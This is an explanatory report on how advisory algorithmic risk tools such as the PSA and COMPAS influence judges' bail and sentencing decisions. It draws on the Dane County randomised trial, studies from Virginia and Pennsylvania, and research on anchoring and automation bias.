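# How AI advice shapes decisions that humans have the legal power to make

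## What is an advisory AI judgement, and who still holds the power to decide?

An advisory AI judgement is an AI system's assessment of a case that a human decision-maker is legally free to reject. American courts have used simple versions for decades, mostly scores that estimate how likely a person is to commit another crime or miss a court date. Newer systems also summarise case files, draft text and answer legal questions. The law usually leaves the decision with a human.

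For example, soon after an arrest in Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge holds a bail hearing to decide whether the arrested person may go home until the case ends, and on what terms. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports on a trial that ran there from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. The judge received a printout whenever the case number ended in an even digit. It gave three risk scores, the age and criminal history used to calculate them, and a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which is a signed promise to return to court. The judge could accept the recommendation, modify it or ignore it. In every case the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family and from the prosecutor about the arrest.

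A decision right is the legal power to make a decision that binds others, and the Dane County judge held all of it. Influence is the change in decisions that comes from showing the advice to the person deciding. Imai and colleagues found that people with higher risk scores received harsher bail decisions whether or not the judge had the printout. A judge's decision will often match a scoring tool's output because both are based on the same long criminal record. The agreement rate, the share of cases in which the human decision matches the advice, therefore cannot measure influence on its own. Measuring influence also requires knowing what the judge would have decided without the advice.

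The judge's order also does not fully determine what happens to the defendant. *Triage Score* (2026), which draws on a trial of the same instrument in Utah, cautions that "release" in this research means only that the judge asked for no cash bail, and that these defendants do not always get out of jail. Cash bail leads to jail only for people who cannot pay it. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a Kentucky defendant who spent 83 days in jail before his trial because he could not pay the $7,500 bail a judge set in 2018.

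### From a prediction to a binding rule

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) orders decision systems by how heavily they rely on an algorithm. At one end, humans decide without any information from an algorithm. In the next system they see a prediction, such as a 20% chance of rearrest, and in the one after that they also see a recommendation, such as "release without money bail". At the other end, a rule converts the algorithm's output into the outcome, and nobody has discretion to depart from it. AI judgements are advisory in the two middle cases, where a human sees the algorithm's output and then decides.

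Predictions and recommendations often appear in the same document, but a prediction is only a claim about what will happen. To turn it into a recommendation, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, which no amount of data can determine.

In Kentucky, for example, pretrial officers scored defendants on a checklist from 0 to 24 points and told judges whether the total counted as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new state law recommended no money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk, meaning fewer than 14 points. That covered 90% of cases, although judges had previously waived money bail in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off matching the judges' existing practice would have been below 4 points. The legislature set a higher cut-off because it wanted more people released, but the scoring didn't change. Judges who disagreed with a recommendation could override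 it by saying a few words, such as "flight risk", to the officer on the phone.

The boundary between advice and decision is blurry. A statistical model produces a probability, and someone must then decide where "high risk" begins. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) ask whether a 35% chance of reoffending should count as high, and whether violent crimes deserve a lower threshold than others. They rightly regard these as normative questions. A judge who hears only "high risk" has already received someone else's opinion about how much risk is too much, even if nobody has recommended anything.

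### How the Public Safety Assessment works

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring tool that estimates how likely a person is to reoffend or miss court. The Dane County trial used the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation, an American philanthropy, developed it in 2013. The PSA uses nine factors: the person's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge is pending, prior misdemeanor, felony and violent convictions, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any past sentence of incarceration. It does not use race or gender.

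Each factor earns a whole number of points. According to Albright, the developers derived the weights from a dataset of 750,000 observations. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi believe the developers used logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and rounded the results to make scoring easy.

The scoring rules are public, so anyone can work through a case. Take an invented 24-year-old, arrested for a non-violent offence while another charge is pending, who has one misdemeanor conviction and missed one court date last year. The point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide from the national initiative that supports courts using the tool, give these results:

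| Fact about the person | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 24 | not used | 0 | not used |
| Current charge is not violent | not used | not used | 0 |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One misdemeanor conviction, no felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No violent conviction | not used | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
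| No older missed court date | 0 | not used | not used |
| No past sentence of incarceration | not used | 0 | not used |
| **Total points** | **4** | **5** | **2** |
| **Reported result** | **4 out of 6** | **4 out of 6** | **no violence flag** |

If he were 22, his youth would add two points to the new-arrest column and lift that score from 4 to 5.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbid courts from merging the three results into one number or calculating them by hand. They also require every report to list the person's result on each of the nine factors, so a judge or defence lawyer can check where a score came from.

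The advice on what to do with these scores comes from a table that local officials write, and these tables vary widely. The *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)*, a sample grid from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and Calaveras County Probation Department in rural California, puts the 24-year-old at Level 1, the lowest. Beside his scores, it lists a 73% likelihood of appearing in court and a 68% likelihood of staying free of arrest. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* puts the same pair of scores at Risk Level 4, the second-highest level. The comparison is rough because the two sets of levels may not carry the same conditions. Still, the same man looks like a routine release in one place and a serious concern in the other, entirely because officials drew the grids differently.

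The early version of this table, the Decision Making Framework, matched scores and charges to a recommended decision, which in Dane County could be cash bail. The foundation replaced it in 2018 with the Release Conditions Matrix, which helps in choosing conditions such as reminders and check-ins. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* says the matrix applies only after a judge has decided on release and should never recommend detention or money bail. It also tells courts to avoid orange and red in the grid, because those colours can needlessly alarm decision-makers. This advice apparently assumes that presentation alone can influence a judge who is free to ignore the recommendation.

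### COMPAS, and how simple most of these tools are

COMPAS is a commercial product of the company Northpointe, now called equivant, and dates from 1998. Criminal justice agencies use it for decisions about placement and supervision. The company's own *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) presents its violence score as a weighted sum:

violent risk = − (w₁ × age) − (w₂ × age at first arrest) + (w₃ × history of violence) + (w₄ × vocational and educational problems) + (w₅ × history of noncompliance)

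Each weight w depends on how strongly that item correlated with later violent offences in the company's data. Age has a large effect on the score. In the guide's hypothetical example, a man of 51 who was first arrested at 33 scores 3 on a ten-point scale, despite a long list of violent arrests. If he were 25 and first arrested at 16, he would score 8.

Those ten points are deciles, which rank a person against a reference population that the agency selects, such as prisoners or people on probation. A decile of 8 places the person above roughly 70% of that population, but it is easily misread as an 80% chance of offending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. If the reference population is unusually violent, someone with a "low" score may still be quite dangerous. The guide says to expect staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10% of cases, and it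 encourages them to override it and record why.

Accounts of how COMPAS works internally conflict. Albright calls it a black-box machine learning model with hundreds of inputs. The company, equivant, says in its *Official Response to Science Advances* that the risk assessment has only six, and that most of the 137 items critics had counted measure a person's needs and play no role in prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite reconstructions that suggest COMPAS is close to a simple additive formula. However, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) tried to rebuild the model in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* and found that its scores did not seem to depend linearly on age, contrary to what the company had stated. COMPAS is most likely a fairly ordinary statistical formula that treats age in some undisclosed way, but unlike with the PSA, a defendant cannot confirm this.

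The tools in use are mostly unsophisticated, even when their workings are secret. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that most rely on older statistical methods. They found only one working example of advanced machine learning in this field, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole, which used a random forest, a technique that combines the results of many decision trees.

The predictions are also not especially accurate. A review they cite covered six pretrial instruments, including the PSA and COMPAS, and reported scores between 0.64 and 0.73 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one person who went on to fail and one who did not, the tools would rank the pair correctly about two times in three. That is useful to a judge, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one defendant.

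### Summaries, drafts and chatbot opinions

Risk scores dominate the research because they can be checked against what happened, such as whether the defendant came to court. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that the legal correctness of an opinion, or the right sum in damages, is far harder to measure. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also list document summarisation, transcription, evidence evaluation and document assembly among the court uses of AI that are already in place or proposed, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Can courts safeguard fairness in an AI age?* (2025) mentions tasks from analysing DNA to recommending prison sentences.

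Many of the newer forms of AI advice come from large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can summarise, argue and draft. They fit awkwardly on Albright's spectrum. A case summary need not predict or recommend anything, but it determines which facts a busy reader sees first and which are left in the file. A draft ruling is a recommendation with the reasons already written. A chatbot's opinion of a famous case may reach the public, and through the public the court, without either side putting it in evidence. All of these are advisory in the legal sense, because the human may ignore them, but they don't include a number that a researcher can easily compare with the final decision.

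### The people who decide

The freedom to reject advice is more useful to some decision-makers than to others because they work under different rules. The table shows the usual rules in the United States, though there are many local exceptions.

| Decision-maker | Alone or as a group | Reasons | Review | Answers to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge on bail or sentence | Alone | Often, but brief at bail hearings | A higher court | Voters in many states; federal judges hold office for life |
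| Criminal jury | Group, in secret | None | Appeal after a conviction; an acquittal is final | Nobody, once the trial ends |
| Parole board | Usually several members | Usually short, for a refusal | Narrow review in court | Most often the governor who appoints the members |
| Company board | Group, by vote | Minutes, seldom public | Lawsuits by shareholders, in which courts tend to defer | Shareholders |

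A judge who explains a sentence may reveal how much an AI score influenced it, which allows a higher court to review that influence. Juries give no explanation, so an AI assessment could sway a verdict without anyone outside the jury room knowing. Elected judges may also lose votes if they release someone against the AI's advice and newspapers then report that the person has committed another crime, a risk jurors don't face. When a group decides, a member who trusts the AI must still persuade the others, but may shape the whole discussion by speaking first.

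Officials can reject the advice, and some do so freely. Pruss (2023) interviewed judges in Pennsylvania and found that they overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool. In Kentucky, however, Albright found that bail decisions shifted once a recommendation appeared.

Advice can change what a decision-maker believes by supplying information, by anchoring (pulling their judgement towards a number they saw first), or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It can also change the consequences of acting on their beliefs without changing the beliefs themselves, when following the advice shifts some of the blame for a bad outcome away from them, or when procedure makes departing from it slow and conspicuous. Advice can also influence decisions less directly, by controlling what the decision-maker reads or shaping what answer the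 public already expects.

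## How much do judges follow algorithmic advice?

A judge who follows AI advice might have made the same decision without it. PBS Wisconsin described a bail case that came before Brian Asmus, a Dane County court commissioner, in May 2018. The defendant faced several misdemeanor charges and had once failed to appear in court. Asmus thought the case was a close call and followed the Public Safety Assessment's recommendation of a signature bond with no conditions. The recommendation may have kept the man out of jail if Asmus was leaning towards cash bail, but it changed nothing if he was already leaning towards release. Nobody can tell from this one case which happened, and even Asmus may not know.

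D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, explains why the problem is so stubborn. Researchers can run software on an old case as often as they like, but they cannot rerun the person. Once a judge has decided a case with the advice in view, there is no record of what the same judge would have done without it. The way round this is to compare groups of cases. A court calculates the advice in every case, shows it to the judge in a random half, and counts how often the decision matches the advice in each half. Then:

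influence = agreement rate with the advice shown − agreement rate with the advice hidden

Suppose a judge's decisions match the algorithm's advice in 70% of cases where the judge sees it and in 65% of cases where it is hidden. The advice's influence is the difference, 5 percentage points, because the judge would have matched it 65% of the time without seeing it.

A tool might raise agreement from 30% to 50%, an influence of 20 points, while the judge still rejected its advice half the time. Influence is a net figure, so if the advice brings six decisions in every hundred into line but irritates the judge into departing from it in one other, the influence is 5 points.

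### The Dane County trial

Dane County ran the first randomised field trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions. Staff calculated the advice for every case, including those in which the judge never saw it, so we can compare how often decisions matched the advice when the judge saw it and when the judge did not. According to Imai and colleagues, a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival and nobody else knew which number came next. A prosecutor therefore could not control whether the judge would see the advice in a given case.

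Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, give the counts for 1,891 cases from the trial's first year:

| | Advice hidden | Advice shown |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Tool chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Tool chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
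| **All cases** | **943** | **948** |
| **Agreement rate** | **69.9%** | **75.5%** |

The influence was therefore 5.6 percentage points (75.5 − 69.9). The standard error was 2.0 points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 2 to 10.

The judge's decisions matched the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time when the recommendations were hidden from the judge. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly report this figure as how often judges followed recommendations they had received.

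Advice cannot change a decision that already matches it, so the printout could have changed the decision in only about 30% of cases. It increased agreement with the advice by a net 5.6 percentage points, equivalent to a little under one in five of those cases. By this measure, the tool's effect looks larger than the headline number suggests.

Imai and colleagues had reported from essentially the same data that the printout had little overall effect on the judge's decisions. This is compatible with the rise in agreement, because decisions shifted in opposite directions depending on the recommendation. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge imposed it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When the tool recommended a signature bond, the judge imposed cash bail in 15% of cases without the printout and 11% with it. These shifts almost cancelled out, so the overall rate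 of cash bail was about 25% without the printout and about 26% with it.

The judge still overrode the advice in about a quarter of the cases where it was shown, and was more lenient than the tool in 162 of those 232 overrides. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found that the rise in agreement was clearest for white defendants and for male defendants, although differences between subgroups this small deserve some caution.

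Two features of the trial make the 5.6 points harder to interpret. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer could also see the printout, so some of its influence may have reached the judge through their arguments (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). The same officials also decided cases both with and without the printout. If they learned the tool's way of weighing a criminal record and applied it to the cases without a printout, the trial would understate the tool's influence.

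Random assignment protected the trial's comparison from other reforms under way at the time. From July 2016, ten months before the tool arrived, a local rule required most first hearings to take place within 48 hours of arrest. The county also expanded text-message reminders of court dates and reduced drug testing. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, warn that the new rule could make the tool's effect harder to isolate. Comparing the years before and after the tool arrived would have mixed its effect with those of the other changes, but in the trial, cases with and without the printout went through the same reforms.

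### More agreement, but no better outcomes

In a bail decision, a false negative is a signature bond for someone who then misses court or commits a new crime, and a false positive is cash bail for someone who would have done neither on a signature bond. Researchers can count false negatives from court records, but they can't count false positives because nobody sees what a person given cash bail would have done on a signature bond. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem.

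Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial gets round part of the problem. Chance puts roughly the same share of people who would misbehave on a signature bond into each half. It follows that:

change in false positives = change in cash bail + change in false negatives

Suppose that showing judges the advice produces two more cash bail orders per hundred cases, and one fewer person who receives a signature bond and then misses court. One of the two extra orders must have gone to someone who would have missed court, so the other is a false positive, an order for someone who would have appeared. This calculation gives the difference in false positives between cases with and without the advice, but not the total in either group. The difference is enough to tell whether the advice helped.

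In Dane County, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that algorithmic advice made no statistically significant change in either kind of error, or in the two combined, whether the outcome was a missed court date, a new crime or a new violent crime.

Those figures come from interim data. Danser and colleagues report on the full 30 months and reach much the same conclusion, that decisions shifted modestly towards the advice and outcomes did not change. The shift could be sizeable for some groups. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when officials saw the printout, compared with 58% when they did not. Cash bail of $500 or less accounted for most of the difference, rising from 19% to 30%. Across all defendants, 28% went on to new criminal activity in cases with a printout and 27% in cases without one, a difference well within chance.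 Missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. The scores may have been poor at separating risky people from safe ones in Dane County, where people with high and low scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have done little to change behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter bail order, and that the rest would act the same way under either. If that is right, even an excellent tool could not have improved outcomes much.

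Unchanged outcomes are weak evidence that judges ignored the advice. In the interim report, Greiner and colleagues found that bail types and amounts varied less when the printout was available. They call this change strong, whereas the shift towards the recommendations was mild. The agreement rate misses part of this change because it records only whether the judge chose cash bail, not the amount. A reduction from $2,000 to $300 may well matter to the defendant, but both orders count as cash bail.

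### Virginia, where judges overrode the advice and still moved

Virginia has used a risk tool for longer than Dane County, but without random assignment. Since 2003, its sentencing tool has identified low-risk people convicted of drug and property offences as candidates for alternatives to prison. In 2016 the tool rated 46% of eligible offenders as low risk, and judges gave 42% of that group an alternative sentence. The 42% measures how often judges' sentences matched the tool's advice for this group, but some of these people would have avoided prison without the tool.

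Stevenson and Doleac examined how judges there used risk scores. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of that work, judges often overrode the advisory recommendations. Defendants' age, marital status and employment predicted departures towards leniency. Race also predicted departures, with black defendants receiving longer sentences.

Judges can often override a tool's advice and still be influenced by it, as the sentencing of young defendants in Virginia shows. Virginia's tool, like the PSA and COMPAS, counts youth as a risk, whereas courts have traditionally treated it as a reason for leniency. *Evidence-based sentencing and scientific evidence*, which reviews the Virginia findings, reports that young people's sentences became harsher relative to other people's, and their chance of imprisonment rose. The increase would have been several times larger if judges had followed the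 recommendations in every case.

The scores had the opposite effect for sex offenders, whose sentences became less severe. Judges may have learned that they had overestimated these offenders' risk of reoffending, but Stevenson and Doleac think it more plausible that a low score protected judges from blame for lenient sentences.

Judges in Virginia also became less responsive to the scores over time, whereas a common fear about automation bias is that people grow lazier and defer more as they get used to a machine. However, Virginia is only one state, and the decline alone does not show whether judges had found faults in the scores or had stopped looking at them.

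Some Virginia judges hardly looked at risk assessments. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) notes that the state's judges differed widely in their attitudes to risk assessment and in how much they knew about it. In a survey, a strong majority agreed that the risk of reoffending should count in sentencing eligible offenders. Others were scathing about the worksheets, and one judge put them in the same category as psychics. Some did not fully realise that risk assessment was available at sentencing, which is unsurprising given that they had received almost no training on it.

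Most judges in the same survey said their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A recommendation for drug treatment is little use if the nearest programme is full or doesn't exist, and judges used alternatives more often where local treatment services were better. When judges don't follow an algorithm's advice, the reason may sometimes be a shortage of places rather than distrust.

### Pennsylvania, where there was little advice to follow

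Pennsylvania's Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument, which courts began using in July 2020, had even less effect. Pruss interviewed 23 people in the state's criminal justice system, 15 of them judges. Judges said they ignored the tool because it was "useless", "boring" and "a non-thing". The state's Sentencing Commission, which built the tool, found in an initial analysis that it had made no difference to sentences.

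Pruss attributes the judges' response to how the courts and the Commission worked, not to a dislike of algorithms. Even judges who strongly supported risk assessment in general dismissed this tool.

Part of the answer is that the Commission removed the tool's most controversial parts, one at a time, in response to criticism. A 2010 state law had required the Commission to develop the tool, and between 2017 and 2019 the Commission received more than 100 public testimonies, nearly all hostile. Critics warned that the tool would reinforce racial bias, and probation officers complained about the extra work. An earlier version would have shown judges a person's risk score and how it compared with other people's. The final version calculates a score from 0 to 18 but shows the judge only a small text box, which reads "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else.

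"Additional Information" is a suggestion to order a pre-sentence investigation report, a background report on the defendant that probation staff usually prepare. The report was meant to help the judge identify people suited to an alternative sentence. Counties already had their own habits about when to order these reports, and the tool barely changed them. A judge who already orders a report for nearly everyone learns nothing from a suggestion to order one. The Commission also had trouble informing judges about the tool.

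Pruss approached 86 judges, and 17% of them, in five counties, took part. Those who agreed were probably more familiar with risk tools than their colleagues, which makes their lack of interest more striking. Interviews rely on judges' own accounts of their habits, and people can misjudge what influences them, but the Commission's own analysis of sentencing data points the same way. Pennsylvania probably shows what happens when an institution removes almost all the content from its advice, and is weaker evidence about how judges respond to a clear recommendation.

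### What would happen if judges followed the advice more often?

In *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a study for the research institute RAND, Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) compared judges who followed a pretrial tool's release recommendations to different degrees. Fifteen per cent of the judges followed fewer than 40% of these recommendations, and 22% followed more than 70%.

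When judges departed from a recommendation, it was often because they gave more weight than the tool did to a person's criminal history or the seriousness of the charge. A judge's age, previous occupation and district helped to predict how often they followed the advice, but half of the variation between judges was unrelated to anything the researchers could observe about them. A defendant's outcome therefore depends a good deal on which judge hears the case.

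Judges who followed the tool's advice at high rates released more than three times as many defendants as judges who followed it at low rates. But defendants who came before the two groups reoffended at the same rate, and racial disparities in detention were smaller where judges followed the tool more. Anwar and colleagues conclude that if the judges with low rates followed the advice more often, courts could release more people and reduce racial disparities without making the public less safe.

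This result is important if it holds, but "following" here means agreeing with the recommendation. A lenient judge will agree with most recommendations to release even without reading them. If both groups of judges received similar defendants, the comparison is good evidence about what happens when judges release more people. It does not show that the tool made anyone more lenient, or that pressing a strict judge to consider its advice more carefully would have the same effect.

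The finding on safety fits the Dane County estimate that bail decisions rarely change behaviour. But when Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if Virginia judges had always followed the tool, they found shorter sentences and less imprisonment, with slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If judges had imprisoned the more dangerous people within each score, for reasons absent from the data, the true increase in reoffending would be larger. None of these comparisons shows whether an individual judge's overrides improve on the advice.

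### The overall verdict so far

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the research in 2026 and concluded that AI advice has had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They also saw no sign that judges rely on it too heavily. Laboratory studies have found similarly modest effects. In one experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, participants who saw an algorithm's advice changed their own predictions in only 7% of cases.

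Algorithmic advice had a modest effect on judges' decisions in Dane County. The effect is harder to call modest in a meta-analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, which pooled 22 observational studies and found that risk tools reduced incarceration with an odds ratio of 0.63. They call this reduction small, but it would lower an incarceration rate of 50% to about 39%. A better reason for caution is that more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The Dane County results also don't show how large the effect is elsewhere, such as in Kentucky, where Albright found that bail decisions shifted once a recommendation appeared.

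Their claim about over-reliance has weaker support. It rests mainly on frequent overrides and the fading effect in Virginia. Frequent overrides show that judges do not accept all the advice, but not that they check it properly when they accept it. In Dane County, the judge rejected about a quarter of the recommendations, but in some other cases the advice changed the judge's decision.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge that the evidence is limited. The good studies cover only a few tools, almost all in American courts. Most of the tools use old statistical methods, and hardly any studies have followed judges for long enough to see how their habits change. The review's search was not exhaustive, so it may have missed relevant work. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also say they cannot tell whether the small effects are specific to these tools or would persist with better ones.

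### Why this does not settle the matter for language models

The review leaves out AI that generates documents, and its findings on other instruments are weak evidence of how judges would respond to such AI. A Dane County judge had an obvious reason to override the PSA, because its nine inputs did not include the police officer's account of the incident. A language model can process that account, along with a clinical report or a transcript of the hearing, so the judge would lose that reason to override its advice. The judge may still have information the model lacks, such as how the defendant behaved in court.

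A language model can also give a judge a page of reasons for its recommendation, in the kind of prose judges write, and answer follow-up questions. This could make the advice more influential. It could also expose bad reasoning that a number alone would have hidden, and so make judges more willing to reject the advice. The studies of risk scores cannot show which effect is stronger, because a score such as 4 out of 6 came with no explanation.

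Judges might also follow algorithmic advice more often if it were more accurate. If Danser and colleagues are right that the scores sorted people poorly in Dane County, judges there had little reason to defer to them. We can therefore infer little from the judges' restraint about how they would treat a system that was usually right, or one that only sounded right.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also used the Dane County data for an early test of a language model. They gave Llama 3, an openly available model from Meta, the same information about each defendant that the PSA uses, and asked it to choose between release and cash bail and explain its choice. It was harsher than the human judge and would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail. The test compared Llama 3's decisions with the judge's, but no judge saw its answers, so its influence as an adviser is unknown. Llama 3 is also an old model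 now, and it was not given the police accounts.

A court could estimate how much judges follow a language model's bail recommendations by repeating the Dane County design. It would generate a recommendation in every case, show it to the judge in a random half, and compare how often the judge's decision matched the recommendation in each half. Case summaries don't recommend a decision, so researchers would have to compare rulings made with and without a summary, across enough cases to detect a difference.

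## Why does advice change a decision-maker's mind?

A judge may follow an algorithm's advice because it is evidence. If a tool is right more often than chance, its output carries some information about the defendant. But judges also change their minds for worse reasons. A number can change the sentence a judge gives even when everyone knows the number is meaningless, and a machine's answer can stop people from reading the case file properly.

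### How far a rational judge would move

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the size of the change:

odds after the advice = odds before the advice × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the tool gives this advice about people who are later rearrested than about people who aren't. If a hypothetical tool flags 60% of the people who will be rearrested and 30% of those who won't, a flag has a ratio of 2. The tool would score 0.65 on the accuracy measure described earlier, much like the pretrial instruments that courts use. If a judge puts a defendant's chance of rearrest at 30%, the odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. A flag doubles the odds to 0.86, which is a probability of 46%. If the tool does not flag the defendant, the ratio is 40% ÷ 70%, or 0.57, and the probability falls to 20%.

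These changes are sizeable, but many decisions would stay the same. A judge who sets cash bail only when the chance of rearrest is above 50% would release this defendant with or without the flag. Some of the restraint that judges showed in Dane County and Virginia may just be good reasoning about a mediocre tool.

The calculation also depends on the advice being new information, but the judge and the tool often work from the same criminal record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that the judge can see things that nobody entered into the system, such as remorse or a gang tattoo, and can be distracted by things that have little to do with risk, such as tiredness. If the judge arrived at 30% after reading the criminal record, that estimate already includes most of the information behind the flag, and doubling the odds would count the same convictions twice. The right ratio might then be only 1.2,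 which would raise the estimate from 30% to 34%.

When the advice is itself a probability, a simpler rule will do. If the judge's errors and the tool's errors are independent, the judge should move this fraction of the way towards the tool's number:

weight on the advice = (judge's typical error)² ÷ [(judge's typical error)² + (tool's typical error)²]

A judge who is as accurate as the tool should move halfway from their own estimate to the tool's. If the judge typically misses by 20 points and the tool by 10, the tool's estimate should get a weight of 20² ÷ (20² + 10²), or 0.8, so a judge who started at 40% and was advised 60% should end at 56%.

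### Anchoring, or why a random number changes a sentence

Tversky and Kahneman, the psychologists who first described anchoring, spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the share of African nations in the United Nations was above or below the number it landed on, then asked for their best estimate. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, reports that people who saw 65 guessed 45% on average and people who saw 10 guessed 25%. The number on the wheel is no evidence about the United Nations, so under Bayes' rule it should not have changed people's estimates.

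Experienced judges do much the same. Englich and Mussweiler gave trial judges, who averaged more than 15 years' experience, the file of a rape case and a sentencing demand from a computer science student playing the prosecutor. Judges who considered a demand of 34 months gave sentences almost 8 months longer than those who considered a demand of 12 months. The difference in sentences was roughly a third of the 22-month difference in demands.

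A sentencing demand can influence legal professionals even when it is presented as random, so its effect doesn't depend on it hinting at a reasonable sentence. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes two experiments, both about a woman caught stealing from a supermarket for the twelfth time. In one, judges and prosecutors read a demand for either three or nine months on probation and were clearly told that the number was random. In the other, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give the same two numbers. Both groups gave higher sentences after the higher number, although 79% of the junior lawyers said the demand was irrelevant to their decision.

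*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the original paper, also found the effect when the demand came from an irrelevant source. In other experiments that Englich reviews, the effect appeared even when a journalist asked whether the sentence would be above or below three years, or when a spectator shouted "Give him five years in jail!" Senior judges were as biased as junior lawyers and felt more certain of their sentences.

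Psychologists still disagree about how anchoring works. On one account, a judge who considers whether 34 months is the right sentence first looks for facts that would support it, and those facts then come to mind more easily when the judge picks a sentence. On another, the judge's view of the case stays the same and only the number used to express it shifts. An anchor has less effect when it measures something different from what is being judged. A figure for the height of the Brandenburg Gate changes guesses about its height more than guesses about its width. By the same logic, a risk score of 4 out of 6 should affect a bail amount less than a recommendation in dollars would. However, the demands in these experiments came from people or were random, and none came from an algorithm.

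Anchoring is one of the few effects that researchers have tested widely on legal professionals. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making* (Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, 2021) pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Seeing an anchor, rather than none, moved decisions by 0.58 standard deviations, usually considered a medium effect. The figure was 0.49 for legal professionals and 0.64 for lay people, a difference small enough to be chance.

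These numbers are probably somewhat too high for real courts. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished, and many of the experiments with professionals were small (the random-demand experiment had 39 participants and the dice experiment had 52). Among studies with written materials and a control group, the effect was also a little smaller when participants read a fuller account of the case, and real judges have even more information than those participants did.

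### Automation bias, or why people stop looking

Automation bias depends on trust in the machine, whereas an anchor influences even people who think it is worthless. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on algorithmic advice in hiring, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias causes. A commission error is following wrong advice, as when a judge sets cash bail because a tool mistakenly recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. For example, a judge might skim past a threat in the police account because the printout shows no violence flag.

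Skitka and colleagues, quoted in *Black Box Warning*'s discussion of medical chatbots, attribute the influence of advice to effort. They say that once an automated cue is present, people are less likely to look for other information or think hard about what they have. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete for their attention. By extrapolation, the same may happen in a bail court with a long list of cases and a few minutes for each.

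The best measurements come from medicine, where decisions can be compared with a right answer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly.

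| Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. That effect is far larger than any in the field studies of judges. However, the experiment was designed to produce trust by showing radiologists ten correct predictions in a row with the answers attached. Judges never get such a run, and they may not learn for months, if ever, whether a risk score was right about someone. *Black Box Warning* mentions a less extreme result for heart tracings, where clinicians accepted a computer's mistaken diagnosis of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases.

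People seem to be less prone to automation bias when they are sure of their own decisions. *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, an article in the patient-safety trade publication PSQH, credits this finding to Goddard and colleagues, among others. Many judges are very sure of their decisions, which may be one reason they override risk scores so often. But confidence does not protect against anchoring, as Englich's senior judges showed.

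### Do people trust algorithms too little or too much?

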